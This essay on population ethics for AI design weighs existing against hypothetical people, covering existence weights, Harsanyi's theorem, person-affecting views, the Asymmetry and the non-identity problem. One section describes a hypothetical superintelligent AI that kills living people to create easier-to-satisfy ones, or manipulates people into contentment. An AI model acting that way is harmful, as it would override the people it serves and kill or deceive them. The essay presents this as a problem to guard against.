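# Should an AI designer weight existing people above hypothetical people when payoffs are uncertain?

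## The choice, four test options and the terms needed

An AI system that acts for people's benefit will sometimes have to weigh help for people who are alive against a chance that more people will live later. Philosophers have argued about such comparisons since at least the 1970s in population ethics, the study of choices that affect who will exist and how many. A designer faces the problem in practice, because software that ranks options needs some rule for making these comparisons.

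In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley starts with a donor who has $4,500. The donor is confident that giving it to the Against Malaria Foundation would save a child from dying of malaria, and that child would probably live another 70 good years. Giving it to the Nuclear Threat Initiative would raise the probability that humanity survives the coming century by about 10⁻¹⁶, or one in ten quadrillion. The donor expects that a surviving humanity would go on to produce 10¹⁷ good lives of around 70 years each, so the second donation would add ten lives on average, or 700 good years. Since 700 good years are better than 70, the donor should give to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

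Thornley calls this a "quick argument" and thinks there are many ways to resist it. A doubter might reject either of two steps. The first is the multiplication, which turns a minuscule chance of an enormous future into ten lives. The second is the comparison of years, which puts the years of people who may never exist on the same scale as those of a child who exists now and will exist whichever charity gets the money. Someone who recoils from the conclusion may object to either step or both, and we can't tell which from the example alone.

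(Extinction would of course kill people who are alive today as well, so the second donation isn't purely for the benefit of future people. It very nearly is. Eight billion people times 10⁻¹⁶ times 70 years comes to about half an hour of life.)

Most AI systems never face a choice like this. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) identifies those that do. A system that helps allocate money and doctors' time in a hospital trades off the life span, quality of life and fertility of many patients, whether or not anyone wrote those trade-offs down. An open-ended autonomous system that takes important actions without its designers' input could face such a choice at any scale.

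### The basic terms

A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as high as possible. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Utility Engineering* that an agent's preferences fit such a function only if they are complete (for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if it prefers x to y and y to z, it prefers x to z). When the agent knows exactly what each option will bring, only the order of the numbers matters, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 lead to the same choices as scores of 1, 10 and 1,000. Under uncertainty, their sizes also matter, because the agent multiplies them by probabilities.

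Multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results gives an option's *expected value*. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the idea to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which includes the advice to consider both how good a thing is and how likely it is to happen. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the idea its modern foundation in a theorem published in the 1940s. If an agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, then some utility function exists such that the agent always picks the option with the highest expected utility.

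This theorem constrains the form of an agent's preferences but not their content. An agent that cares only about the people now alive can satisfy all four conditions, and so can an agent that cares equally about everyone who might ever live. "Rational agents maximise expected utility" therefore doesn't imply "send the money to the Nuclear Threat Initiative" without a further premise about whose welfare the utility function includes.

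One such premise is *impartial aggregation*, which means adding up everyone's welfare with the same weight, whoever they are and whenever they live. The *total view* applies this to people the choice itself creates, so an outcome is better the greater its total welfare, including theirs. The main rivals are *person-affecting views*, on which the importance of a person's welfare depends on whether, or when, that person exists.

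*Existing people* are those alive when the agent makes the choice. *Hypothetical people* do not exist now, and whether they ever will depends on the choice or on how uncertain events turn out. Future people who will exist whatever anyone does fit neither definition, and how to classify them is a separate problem. The *existence weight*, w, is a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies the welfare of hypothetical people. The welfare of existing people always has a weight of 1. At w = 1 the agent follows the total view. At w = 0 new lives count for nothing, and at w = 0.1 ten new good lives count as much as one life saved.

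### Where an AI system has a utility function

A designer can set the existence weight w directly only if the system has a utility function to put it in, as some systems do. *DeLLMa* (2024) describes a four-stage procedure for making decisions with a language model. The model lists the unknown facts that bear on the user's goal, forecasts a probability for each, and assigns a utility to every combination of fact and action. The procedure then returns the action with the highest expected utility. In a planner like this, w would be a visible number that people could inspect and dispute.

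The chatbots and agents that most people use are trained differently. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and developers use those comparisons to fit a *reward model* that scores responses. They then train the language model to score well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this the predominant method for aligning large language models. The reward model is a utility function of sorts, since it maps each response to a single number. But Mazeika and colleagues warn against confusing it with the values of the trained model, and Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, argues that the human preferences behind it meet essentially none of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, because they drift during labelling, depend on framing, and combine many different qualities into one score.

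Written principles are the other main ingredient. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on *Claude's Constitution*, a long document about the values it wants them to have. Anthropic reports that Claude itself uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. The company says it generally favours good judgment over strict rules and decision procedures, so its approach avoids rules like a fixed w.

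It still makes sense to speak of a utility function in such models as an idealisation, with some care. Mazeika and colleagues gave 23 language models forced choices between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes and found that larger models were more consistent. In the largest, preferences were circular less than 1% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found similar order in seven newer models, whose fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing. They then offered each model a prize for good writing, sometimes an outcome it had ranked high and sometimes one it had ranked low. Blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked prize 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, whereas simply urging the models to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. So the models' rankings did not seem to motivate them.

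Even the ranking can become inconsistent when the form of the question changes. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models how much a described person would pay for particular flights, apartments and hotel rooms, and separately how far a price would have to move to make that person indifferent between two offers. The second answer should follow from the first by subtraction, but the two persistently disagreed. By contrast, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that in a task about accepting or declining contracts, models chose roughly as expected-utility maximisers would, given the chances of success they had stated. A utility function is therefore best taken as a description of the overall pattern the designer wants in a trained language model's choices, and it may describe the model's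 internal workings poorly.

The designer of such a model still ends up with something like an existence weight without having chosen it. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from the pattern of GPT-4o's choices that the OpenAI model would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Nobody set out to teach it that, and a rate of exchange between living and possible people could arise in the same way. Only existing people can rate a model's responses. Eckersley suspects that the direction of the weighting is partly built in, because a system that learns by pooling the preferences of existing people may already lean towards a person-affecting view.

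### Four options

The charity example changes two things at once, so it helps to have cases that change them one at a time. Suppose an agent can pick exactly one of four options:

- **S** (sure rescue) saves 1,000 existing people for certain.
- **R** (risky rescue) has a 1% chance of saving 200,000 existing people, and otherwise saves nobody.
- **F** (future lives) creates 2,000 new good lives for certain.
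- **L** (long shot) has a one-in-a-million chance of adding 10¹⁰, or ten billion, new good lives, and otherwise adds none.

Each life saved or created counts as one equal unit. This is a simplification, because saving someone adds only their remaining years, while creating someone adds a whole life. It makes little difference in Thornley's example, where the child gains about as many years as a future person would live. A working system would probably count years, as the UK's National Health Service does with a measure that adjusts each year of life for its quality.

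| Option | Chance of success | Expected lives, everyone counted equally | Expected lives, existing people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | certain | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| R | 1% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| F | certain | 2,000 | 0 |
| L | one in a million | 10,000 | 0 |

An agent that follows the total view and goes by expected value ranks L first, R and F equal, and S last. An agent that counts only existing people but is still *risk-neutral* ranks R first and S second, with F and L tied at zero. Risk-neutral means going by the expected number of lives, however widely the results might vary.

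S does not come first in either ranking. Many people would pick it, including, I suspect, most designers, but neither of the usual reasons is enough by itself. Helping existing people doesn't favor S over R, which helps twice as many of them in expectation, and certainty doesn't favor S over F, which is just as certain and twice as large. An agent puts S first only if it both counts a new life as less than half of an existing one, which puts F below S, and would give up half of the expected rescues for certainty, which puts R below S.

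### Uncertain benefit and uncertain existence

People who call a benefit "speculative" may doubt that it will arrive, or that the person it is meant for will ever exist. Only the first doubt applies to R, because its 200,000 people are already alive but the rescue may fail. Only the second applies to F, where people's existence depends on the agent's choice rather than on chance. If the agent picks F, 2,000 people will certainly live good lives; otherwise they will never exist, and nobody will have missed out. Both doubts apply to L and to the donation to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

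The comparison of S with L, which designers are most likely to argue about, is close to useless for finding out what an agent values because both doubts favor the same option. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) makes the general point that different preferences can explain the same choice by a model if the beliefs behind it differ too. Comparing R with F is a much better test. The two tie at 2,000, so an agent that prefers R puts existence ahead of certainty, and one that prefers F does the reverse.

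Suppose a designer thinks L is too speculative and multiplies its 10,000 by 0.05. That leaves 500, so S now beats L. The 0.05 could stand for at least three things, each with different consequences for the other options.

It could express disbelief in the one-in-a-million figure. In that case the designer thinks the chance is one in twenty million and should use that as the probability. This corrects the forecast and leaves R and F unchanged.

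The 0.05 could be an existence weight, but then it must also apply to F, which falls from 2,000 to 100 even though nothing about F is in doubt, while R keeps its full 2,000. A designer who is unhappy with that result was probably worried about something other than existence.

On a third reading, the designer might accept the one-in-a-million figure and give new people full weight, but apply the 0.05 because one in a million is a small chance. F then stays at 2,000, and R, which fails 99 times in 100, may need its own penalty. This reading needs the most defence because expected value already multiplies by the probability, which cuts L from ten billion lives to ten thousand. Multiplying by 0.05 then discounts L for its improbability a second time. Some arguments for a second discount appeal to risk aversion in general and others to distrust of very small probabilities, but neither kind concerns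 who exists.

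## What equal weighting recommends and why it is defended

An agent that gives new lives full weight, and doesn't discount L for being improbable, will let 1,000 people die for a one-in-a-million chance of creating ten billion. Defenders of equal weighting usually start from much milder assumptions about how to treat people who all exist already, rather than from a case like that. The most influential argument of this kind is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955.

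### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem is about a fixed group of people and a planner who chooses for them among lotteries, which are options with uncertain results. Everyone agrees on the probabilities. There are three premises:

- Each person's preferences among the lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so each person has a utility function.
- The planner's preferences meet the same conditions.
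- The planner follows the *Pareto principle*. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner. If at least one person prefers lottery X to lottery Y and nobody prefers Y, the planner prefers X.

The planner must therefore rank lotteries by the expected value of a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ, where every weight is positive.

The proof uses the Pareto principle, by which two lotteries that are equally good for each person are equally good for the planner. The planner's score for a lottery can therefore depend only on each person's expected utility. Under expected utility, a coin flip between two lotteries scores exactly halfway between them, both for each person and for the planner. A score with both properties must be a weighted sum of the individual expected utilities, possibly plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

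The premises look harmless, but they already rule out some popular choices. Suppose 200,000 people are in danger. S would rescue a random 1,000 of them, and R has a 1% chance of rescuing them all. Each person's chance of rescue is 0.5% under S and 1% under R, so all 200,000 prefer R, and a planner who picks S for the sake of certainty is overriding every one of them. (If people already know which 1,000 S would rescue, those 1,000 will prefer S, and the planner needs the weights to settle the matter.)

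Nothing so far makes the weights equal. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) explains that this is because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. If Ann's utilities are multiplied by ten and her weight is divided by ten, the planner's ranking stays the same, so "equal weights" means nothing without a common scale for comparing her welfare with Bob's. In *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020) therefore separate two results that often go by the same name. The first yields a weighted sum and needs no comparisons between people. To get an unweighted sum, the second adds such comparisons and a condition of impartiality to the premises, so equal weighting is partly an input to the argument.

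Economists have long argued about the ethical meaning of Harsanyi's theorem and its treatment of inequality, as *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) recounts. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the utilities in the theorem describe how people choose among gambles, which may not measure how well their lives go. *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, 2023) discusses an example from the economist Roger Myerson that illustrates the complaint about inequality. In one lottery, a coin flip decides whether Ann and Bob both receive a benefit or neither does. In another, it decides which of them receives it. Each person has a 50% chance of the benefit in both lotteries, so Harsanyi's planner is indifferent, but someone who cares about equality may well prefer the first, in which Ann and Bob share the same fate.

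### Adding people to the sum

All of this concerns people who exist whatever the planner does. The argument for R over S worked because 200,000 people each had a preference for the planner to respect. In the choice between F and S, the 1,000 people in danger prefer S, while the 2,000 new people have preferences only if the planner picks F. Harsanyi's theorem can't settle how to value adding people because it assumes a fixed population.

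McCarthy and colleagues extend it to cases where the population varies. They list everyone who might exist under either option and work out each person's prospect under each option, meaning the probabilities of the lives that person might lead and of never existing. They then average the prospects for each option and compare which average would be better for a single individual. They derive this procedure from weak assumptions, chiefly that only people's prospects matter and that it makes no difference which person has which prospect.

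This turns a question about populations into a question about one individual: how does never existing compare with living? McCarthy and colleagues leave that open, and they note that their result could lead to the total view, a form of the average view, or something else depending on the answer. Applied to the choice between F and S, the possible answers give very different advice:

| How non-existence compares with life | Resulting view | F or S? |
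|---|---|---|
| As good as a life with zero welfare | Total view | F, by 2,000 to 1,000 |
| As good as a life at some positive level c | Critical-level view | F only if c is less than half the welfare of a good new life |
| Ignored, so a prospect is as good as it would be if the person existed | A form of average view | S, if the new lives are of average quality |
| Not comparable with any life | Options with different expected populations are not comparable | Neither is better |

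Harsanyi himself seems to have favoured the average view, judging by correspondence that McCarthy and colleagues cite.

The average view also has a serious problem. Gustafsson and colleagues describe two prospects that depend on a coin flip. Ann exists with welfare 1 if the coin lands heads, and never exists if it lands tails. Bob exists either way. In the first prospect he gets 1 on heads and 7 on tails, and in the second he gets 9 on heads and 1 on tails. The second is better for Bob in expectation and makes no difference to Ann. But the first has an average welfare of 1 on heads and 7 on tails, for an expected average of 4, while the second has 5 and 1, for an expected average of 3. Someone who maximises expected average welfare would therefore have to choose the first, even though it is worse for Bob and no better for Ann.

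Gustafsson and colleagues prove, from a principle that forbids such choices and a few further assumptions, that the planner must maximise the expected value of a sum over everyone who exists. Each person contributes φ(u) − φ(c), where u is the person's lifetime welfare, φ is some increasing function, and c is the critical level at which adding a life is neither good nor bad. The assumptions do not determine c. If c is zero and φ is linear, this is the total view.

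One of those further assumptions, *anonymity*, rules out existence weights. It is the condition that two outcomes with equally many people and the same pattern of welfare are equally good, whoever the people are. An agent with w = 0.1 violates it by preferring a good life for an existing person to an equally good life for a new person in her place. Because the theorem assumes anonymity, it gives no independent reason to reject existence weights. Gustafsson and colleagues also show that replacing anonymity with another assumption still yields a sum, but one that may weight people differently. A sum with an existence weight has this form.

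Even full impartiality allows some preference among possible people. Spears and Zuber prove that, given some basic assumptions, critical-level views of this kind are equivalent to the rule that it is better to give the higher welfare to possible people who are more likely to exist. Multiplying by probabilities already has this effect, without any extra weight for existing people.

### Being born later and never being born

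If the theorems assume impartiality between existing and hypothetical people, that assumption needs a separate justification. The usual one is that a person's date of birth is morally arbitrary. For example, a hospital system might be able to store vaccine for an outbreak ten years from now. A nine-year-old in that outbreak will suffer just as much as an eleven-year-old, and it is hard to see why her suffering should count for less because she was born after the system decided whether to store the vaccine.

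Wei Dai, in *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, raises the same worry about an AI system that permanently serves only the people alive when it fixes its goals. Dai asks why the whole future should depend on those who "happen to be alive at some arbitrary point in time". One commenter replied that many of those people care about future generations, so a system that satisfied their preferences would look after future people to some extent. That is true, but the welfare of a child born in 2100 would then depend on how generous people feel today.

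The argument from arbitrariness is convincing when people differ only in when they live. The nine-year-old, for example, will exist whether or not the hospital stores the vaccine. But Option F affects whether people exist at all, and opponents of equal weighting have a strong reply in that case, which is that a merely possible person has no complaint if nobody creates them. An agent that picks F over S lets 1,000 people die, each of whom could demand a justification, while picking S leaves nobody who could demand one.

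Thornley finds two claims behind many views of this kind. The first is that one outcome can't be better than another unless it is better *for* somebody, and the second is that existing can't be better for a person than not existing. The philosopher John Broome argued for the second claim roughly on the grounds that if existing were better for Ann than never existing, then never existing would be worse for her, but nothing can be worse for someone who never exists. Ingmar Persson, however, holds that non-existence is worse for merely possible people than a good life. Bykvist and Campbell argue in *Persson's merely possible persons* that his argument is invalid as stated and that even a repaired version rests on very doubtful premises.

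Defenders of equal weighting do not need Persson's claim. McCarthy and colleagues point out that many utilitarians accept that existence is never better for the person who exists, but still think a world with one excellent life is better than an empty one. These utilitarians reject the claim that one world can be better than another only if it is better for somebody.

They have good reasons to reject it. Reasoning like Broome's implies that existing can't be *worse* for a person than not existing either, so creating someone whose life is nothing but agony would not make the outcome worse. Hardly anyone accepts that. Most of the person-affecting views that Thornley surveys do count the bad lives an agent creates, but their supporters then have to explain why good lives don't count in the same way. Thornley also discusses a case, suggested by a referee, in which the present generation will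 have wonderful lives whatever happens, but no later generations will exist unless one person endures the small pain of scratching a finger. On the stricter person-affecting views, that person must not scratch the finger, however many wonderful lives would follow.

The missing complaint explains why an agent wrongs nobody by declining to create people. It doesn't show that their lives would have no value, and the finger case strongly suggests that they would have some. If so, the argument supports a weight below 1 better than it supports a weight of 0. A small positive w gives the intuitive answer in both cases, favouring scratching the finger and choosing S over F. But it does much worse in the cases that put most people off equal weighting.

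### Replacing the living

In 2007 DanielLC, a member of an online utilitarian forum, asked whether, if the goal is to make people's preferences match the world, it wouldn't be easier to change the preferences than the world. Wei Dai later applied this question to a superintelligent AI whose utility function adds up satisfaction over everyone who exists in a given history of the world. Such an AI might kill everyone now alive and create people who are easier to satisfy, or it might just talk us into being content with things as they are.

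Suppose a living person has 40 years left, with 60% of her preferences satisfied, which makes 24 satisfied years. A new person, designed to want little, would live 70 years with 90% satisfied, which makes 63. An agent that maximizes total satisfied years would therefore replace the living person with the new one.

Philosophers had discussed the same problem well before that. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, quotes Dale Jamieson stating it in 1984. Knutsson also describes a case called "Suboptimal Earth", in which someone can kill everyone on Earth and replace them with beings whose total welfare would be greater, perhaps only slightly. Under traditional utilitarianism, which combines the total view with the rule that one should always do what is best, this would be right. Critics often dismiss negative utilitarianism, which is concerned only with reducing suffering, because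 it would approve of painlessly killing everyone. Knutsson argues that traditional utilitarianism is at least as vulnerable to such objections.

An existence weight is an unreliable remedy. In the example above, the system keeps the living person alive only if w is below 0.38. If it can support ten new people with the resources she uses, w has to be below 0.038. Any positive weight fails if there are enough newcomers. A weight of zero prevents the killing but doesn't address DanielLC's original worry, because a system that gives weight only to existing people can still alter what they want.

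Defenders of equal weighting have a better remedy in a right not to be killed. The agent never kills people to raise the total, and within that limit it counts everyone equally. Another of Knutsson's examples supports this remedy. A doctor can kill one patient and use her organs to save five others. Everyone involved already exists, so giving existing people extra weight makes no difference, yet the killing seems wrong for much the same reason as in Suboptimal Earth.

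Utilitarians who don't want to add rights to their theory can say that killing is hardly ever the best option in real life. Knutsson lists this among their standard replies. It's a good reply for an ordinary person, but less reassuring for a very powerful AI. Richard Ngo asked utilitarians about Suboptimal Earth in an online discussion, *How do most utilitarians feel about replacement thought experiments?* One commenter argued that they should commit in advance to not doing such things, because cooperating with people of other views works better than conflict. The commenter added that it would be absurd not to leave existing people even one galaxy out of billions. Knutsson answered with a dictator so powerful that they had no tactical reason to consider other people's wishes. The commenter replied that everyone else has reason to stop such a person from gaining that power. For an AI system,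 the designer is partly responsible for doing this. Another contributor thought utilitarians would have to accept replacement, and doubted that intuitions about particular cases are the right way to test a moral theory.

The right also doesn't cover gradual replacement, in which people live out their lives and different beings take over. In that discussion, Wei Dai offered a version in which nearly all humans are utilitarians and choose to replace themselves, and another participant found it much less repugnant. This suggests that much of the horror comes from killing people against their will. The right doesn't apply to the choice between S and F either, because an agent that picks F fails to rescue people but kills no one. A designer who objects to that failure needs another reason.

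### Our Sacrifice

Thornley's second challenge to equal weighting concerns sacrifice rather than killing. He imagines two futures. In the Good Future, Earth supports ten billion people per century for a billion years, for a total of 10¹⁷ wonderful lives. In the Short Future, a disaster ends humanity a century from now, after everyone alive today has died. The eight billion people alive now are on course for wonderful lives, but by making their lives barely worth living, they can shift some probability p from the Short Future to the Good Future. How large must p be before they have to do it?

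The cost is nearly as great as losing eight billion wonderful lives, or 8 × 10⁹. The expected gain is p × 10¹⁷. The two are equal when

p = (8 × 10⁹) ÷ 10¹⁷ = 8 × 10⁻⁸,

or eight in 100 million. Thornley prints 0.0000008, which is eight in ten million, but the division gives a tenth of that. The corrected figure makes his point stronger, because the total view demands the sacrifice for an even smaller chance. He calls this implication "Our Sacrifice".

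Giving hypothetical people a weight of w raises the chance of success the sacrifice needs to 8 × 10⁻⁸ ÷ w. At w = 0.1, this is eight in ten million, the figure Thornley gives. A designer who thinks the sacrifice should need at least a 10% chance of success would have to set w below one in a million. Setting w to 0 avoids this problem but makes the sacrifice wrong even when it is certain to work and the alternative is certain extinction. Thornley notes that the stricter person-affecting views have this result.

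A defender can reply that enormous stakes sometimes justify enormous sacrifices. Many people will agree that the sacrifice would at least be admirable if it were certain to secure 10¹⁷ wonderful lives, and the total view applies the same reasoning to lower probabilities. Thornley mentions another reply, which is to give up the rule that people must always do what is best. The sacrifice could then lead to the better outcome without being anyone's duty. This reply is more natural for people deciding about their own lives than for an AI system deciding on their behalf, although a designer could set a similar limit by forbidding the system to impose such a sacrifice on people who haven't agreed to it.

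Thornley himself doubts that the discomfort arises because the beneficiaries are unborn. He retells the story with humans who reproduce a little like amoebae, each person splitting every 70 years into two continuations, one of which lives on. The people who enjoy the Good Future are now continuations of those who made the sacrifice, connected to them in every way that could matter. The arithmetic is unchanged, and Thornley finds the demand about as implausible as before, because the huge upfront sacrifice and the tiny chance of success still bother him. He admits that he has no argument for this beyond his own reaction. Readers who find the amoeba version much easier to accept have some evidence that they care who benefits.

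### The long shot over the sure rescue

Choosing L over S raises the same problem on a smaller scale, except that the people who lose out die, and their deaths almost certainly achieve nothing.

The standard defence is to imagine the choice repeated many times. An agent that faced it a million times and always picked S would save a billion people. If it always picked L, it could expect one success, worth ten billion new lives, though there is about a 37% chance that every attempt would fail. The defence is strongest when an AI system faces many independent gambles, as one running in many hospitals might. It is weak for a gamble on human extinction, because humanity has only one future and separate attempts to protect it don't average out in the same way.

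The Pareto argument doesn't support L either. It favoured R over S because everyone in danger had a better chance under R. Between L and S, the 1,000 people in danger all prefer S, and nobody who exists prefers L for their own sake. To favour L, the agent has to count the good of people who will almost certainly never exist, which Harsanyi's premises don't justify.

Any w below 0.1 puts S ahead of L, but only because L would create no more than ten billion lives in this example. If L would create a hundred billion, w has to be below 0.01, and with Thornley's figure of 10¹⁷ it has to be below one in a hundred million. To keep S ahead, the designer would have to keep lowering w as estimates of the number of future lives grew. Without some limit, anyone could make a long shot rank above saving the 1,000 people in danger by naming a large enough number, a problem known as Pascal's mugging.

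## Deciding who counts as an existing person

A designer who chooses a low existence weight must still specify whose welfare the agent should apply it to. So far, "existing" has meant alive when the agent chooses. Philosophers have proposed several other tests, which give different results even for a child due next year. Thornley calls the people whose welfare a view discounts *extra*, and classifies person-affecting views partly by their criteria for who counts as extra.

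### Five tests

Under *presentism*, everyone not yet alive is extra. That includes the child who will be nine when she needs a vaccine ten years from now, although she will exist whatever the hospital does. The test is easy to program because it needs only a date of birth, but its answers change as people are born, which complicates long-term plans.

*Actualism* discounts only people who never exist, so the nine-year-old gets full weight. But an agent choosing between S and F can't apply the test until it knows what it will do. If it picks F, the 2,000 new people will exist and outnumber the 1,000 it leaves to die, so F is right. If it picks S, the new people will never exist, so S is right. Under this version, which philosophers call strong actualism, whichever option the agent picks is right.

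*Necessitarianism* discounts anyone whose existence depends on the choice. Suppose an agent managing a fertility clinic's budget can fund a treatment with good newborn care, fund it with poor newborn care, or not fund it. The child would not exist under the third option, so necessitarianism discounts her even when the agent compares good care with poor care.

*Comparativism* avoids this by comparing two options at a time. A person is extra only if she exists in just one of the two. The clinic's child therefore has full weight when the agent compares good care with poor care, and is extra when it compares either kind of care with no treatment. The view needs another rule to combine these comparisons when there are more than two options.

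On *harm-minimisation* views, the agent should choose the option with the least total harm. The harm to a person is the amount by which she could have been better off under another available option, and nobody is harmed in an outcome in which they don't exist. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, illustrates a problem with these views using an example from Jacob Ross. Option 1 leaves Adam with welfare 10. Option 2 gives Adam 20 and creates Eve with 20. If those are the only options, the agent picks option 2. Suppose a third option would give Adam −200 and create Eve with 100. Option 2 now contains 80 units of harm, because Eve could have had 100, while option 1 contains only 10, because Adam could have had 20. The agent therefore switches to option 1, so adding an option that is much worse for Adam, and that the agent doesn't choose, leaves him with 10 instead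 of 20.

Only presentism discounts a child who will be born next year whatever the agent does. But an agent with many options will usually have one under which the child's parents never meet, and on a literal reading of necessitarianism, that one option makes the child an extra person in every comparison. As an agent's options increase, necessitarianism therefore treats more future people the way presentism does.

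An existing person whom nobody can identify is an easier case. Suppose a hospital keeps one dose of antivenom for whichever city resident next needs it. That patient is already alive, and all five tests give them full weight, because the tests depend on whether a person exists, not on whether anyone knows who they are. A system that counts benefits only to people in its records would get this case wrong, whichever definition its designer intended.

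### Bad lives, good lives and what they can justify

Applying the same low weight to good and bad new lives has an ugly result. Thornley imagines that Nikita makes existing people slightly worse off to prevent the creation of a huge number of people with awful lives. If the welfare of extra people doesn't matter at all, Nikita acts wrongly. An agent that gives their welfare a weight of 0.1 would tolerate ten awful new lives to spare one existing person an equally awful life.

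Most defenders therefore accept what Thomas calls the *Asymmetry*. If additional people would certainly have bad lives, and nobody else is affected, we ought not to create them. If they would certainly have good lives, we may create them but don't have to. In a talk on the paper, Thomas explains the difference by saying that a person created with a bad life has a complaint. For a designer, this means the existence weight should apply only to good new lives, and bad ones should count in full.

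Views that accept the Asymmetry differ on what a good new life can justify. In Thornley's example, Nicholas already exists, Vivianne would have a good life with welfare g, and Mana would have a slightly bad one. The last three columns show whether the agent may choose each population over A.

| Population | Nicholas | Vivianne | Mana | Very hard view | Hard view | Soft view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
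| A | 100 | – | – | | | |
| B | 100 | g | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | 100 | g | −1 | No | If g is large enough | If g is large enough |
| D | 99 | g | – | No | No | If g is large enough |

None of these views *requires* the agent to create Vivianne, however good her life would be. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the idea in 1973: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." In the choice between S and F, a hard view requires S because F leaves existing people to die, while a soft view can permit either.

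An existence weight can't reproduce this pattern. Any positive w requires the agent to choose B over A, since B is A plus one good life. Setting w to zero for good lives doesn't work either. If the agent may choose either A or a world where Vivianne gets 50, and either A or a world where she gets 60, a utility function must score all three worlds equally. But an agent that can create her with 60 should obviously not create her with 50.

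The verdicts can even run in a circle. Thomas gives a version of a well-known puzzle:

- In the first outcome, Adam exists alone with 100.
- In the second, Adam, Eve and Cain each have 105.
- In the third, Adam has 95 and the other two have 125 each.

The second outcome is better for Adam than the first and adds two good lives. The third has the same people as the second and 30 more units of welfare. Yet a hard view requires choosing the first over the third, to spare Adam a loss of 5. Utility functions need transitive preferences, so no utility function can rank the second above the first, the third above the second, and the first above the third.

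Thomas resolves the cycle with a method from voting theory, where majorities can also prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. The method, *beatpath*, measures the strength of the reasons for each step and treats a chain of steps as only as strong as its weakest step. Here the steps have strengths 5, 30 and 5. The step from the second outcome to the third has strength 30, but the chain back has strength only 5, so the second outcome is ruled out. The first and third remain permissible. A designer could build this method into an agent, but the agent would then follow a choice procedure instead of maximising a utility function.

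### Healthy or Unhealthy

The tests so far assume that the agent can tell whether two outcomes contain the same person. Thornley describes a choice between creating Healthy, with welfare 100, and creating a different person, Unhealthy, with welfare 1. This is the *non-identity problem*, which Derek Parfit made famous. Unhealthy has a life just worth living and could not have had a better one, because the alternative was to create Healthy instead.

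*Narrow* views track identity strictly and so permit either choice. *Wide* views pair up different people across outcomes, treat Healthy and Unhealthy as counterparts, and require the agent to create Healthy. (The distinction doesn't arise for presentism, which discounts both of them for not being alive yet.)

The problem is much more common than the example suggests. Who is born depends on when people conceive, and Thomas relies on Parfit's argument that most of what we do eventually changes the identities of future people. A new bus timetable, for example, could change when a couple conceives, and so replace the child they would have had next year with a sibling. Somebody will almost certainly be alive in 2200 whatever an agent does now, but hardly any particular person would be alive then under every choice the agent could make.

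A narrow view therefore gives an agent little reason to improve the distant future if life then will be tolerable anyway. In one of Thomas's cases, the present generation can make a small sacrifice so that different people, with much better lives, will exist instead of future people whose lives would be slightly good. On a narrow view, making the sacrifice can be wrong, because the present generation has a complaint if it makes the sacrifice and nobody has a complaint if it doesn't. If the original lives would be slightly bad, the complaints of the people living them count even on a narrow view, and the sacrifice may become obligatory.

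Wide views give the better answer about Healthy, but they have to give up the claim, behind many person-affecting views, that a better outcome must be better for somebody. Creating Healthy isn't better for anyone than creating Unhealthy. Thomas also cites a kind of counterexample from David Boonin. It doesn't seem wrong to create a horse rather than a human, even if horses have lower welfare. So the pairing of counterparts presumably has limits, and someone has to decide what they are.

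### Adding risk

The Asymmetry as stated covers only lives that would certainly be good or certainly be bad, and no real life is certain to be either. The obvious extension is to minimise expected harm. Thomas tests this rule on the creation of Eve, who will have welfare 100 if a coin lands heads or tails and −1 if it lands on its edge. The rule forbids creating her, because doing so adds a tiny risk of harm that could be avoided. Since anyone might turn out to have a bad life, the rule counts against every birth.

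Thomas's alternative rests on three *supervenience principles*, which say when an agent should treat two choices in the same way.

- *Personwise*: each person has the same probability of each combination of results across the options.
- *Statewise*: in each possible state of the world, the same number of people face each combination of results, whoever they are.
- *Scale invariance*: one choice is a copy of the other with every person multiplied by the same number.

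If an agent obeys all three, how it judges choices without risk determines how it judges risky ones. For example, the agent might have to choose between creating nobody and creating Eve, whose payoff has an equal chance of being 10, 10 or −1.

1. Replace Eve with three people whose fortunes always match. By scale invariance, this changes nothing.
2. Rearrange the bad luck so that the first person gets −1 in the first state, the second person in the second state and the third in the third. Each still has one chance in three of −1, so the personwise principle applies.
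3. Every state now contains two people with 10 and one with −1. By the statewise principle it doesn't matter who is who, so give the −1 to the same person every time.

The gamble is now equivalent to creating two people with good lives and one with a slightly bad life for certain, which is Population C again. A very hard view forbids creating Population C, so it must also forbid creating Eve. Hard and soft views permit both. Anyone who finds it absurd to ban births over a small risk of a slightly bad life has good reason to reject the very hard view.

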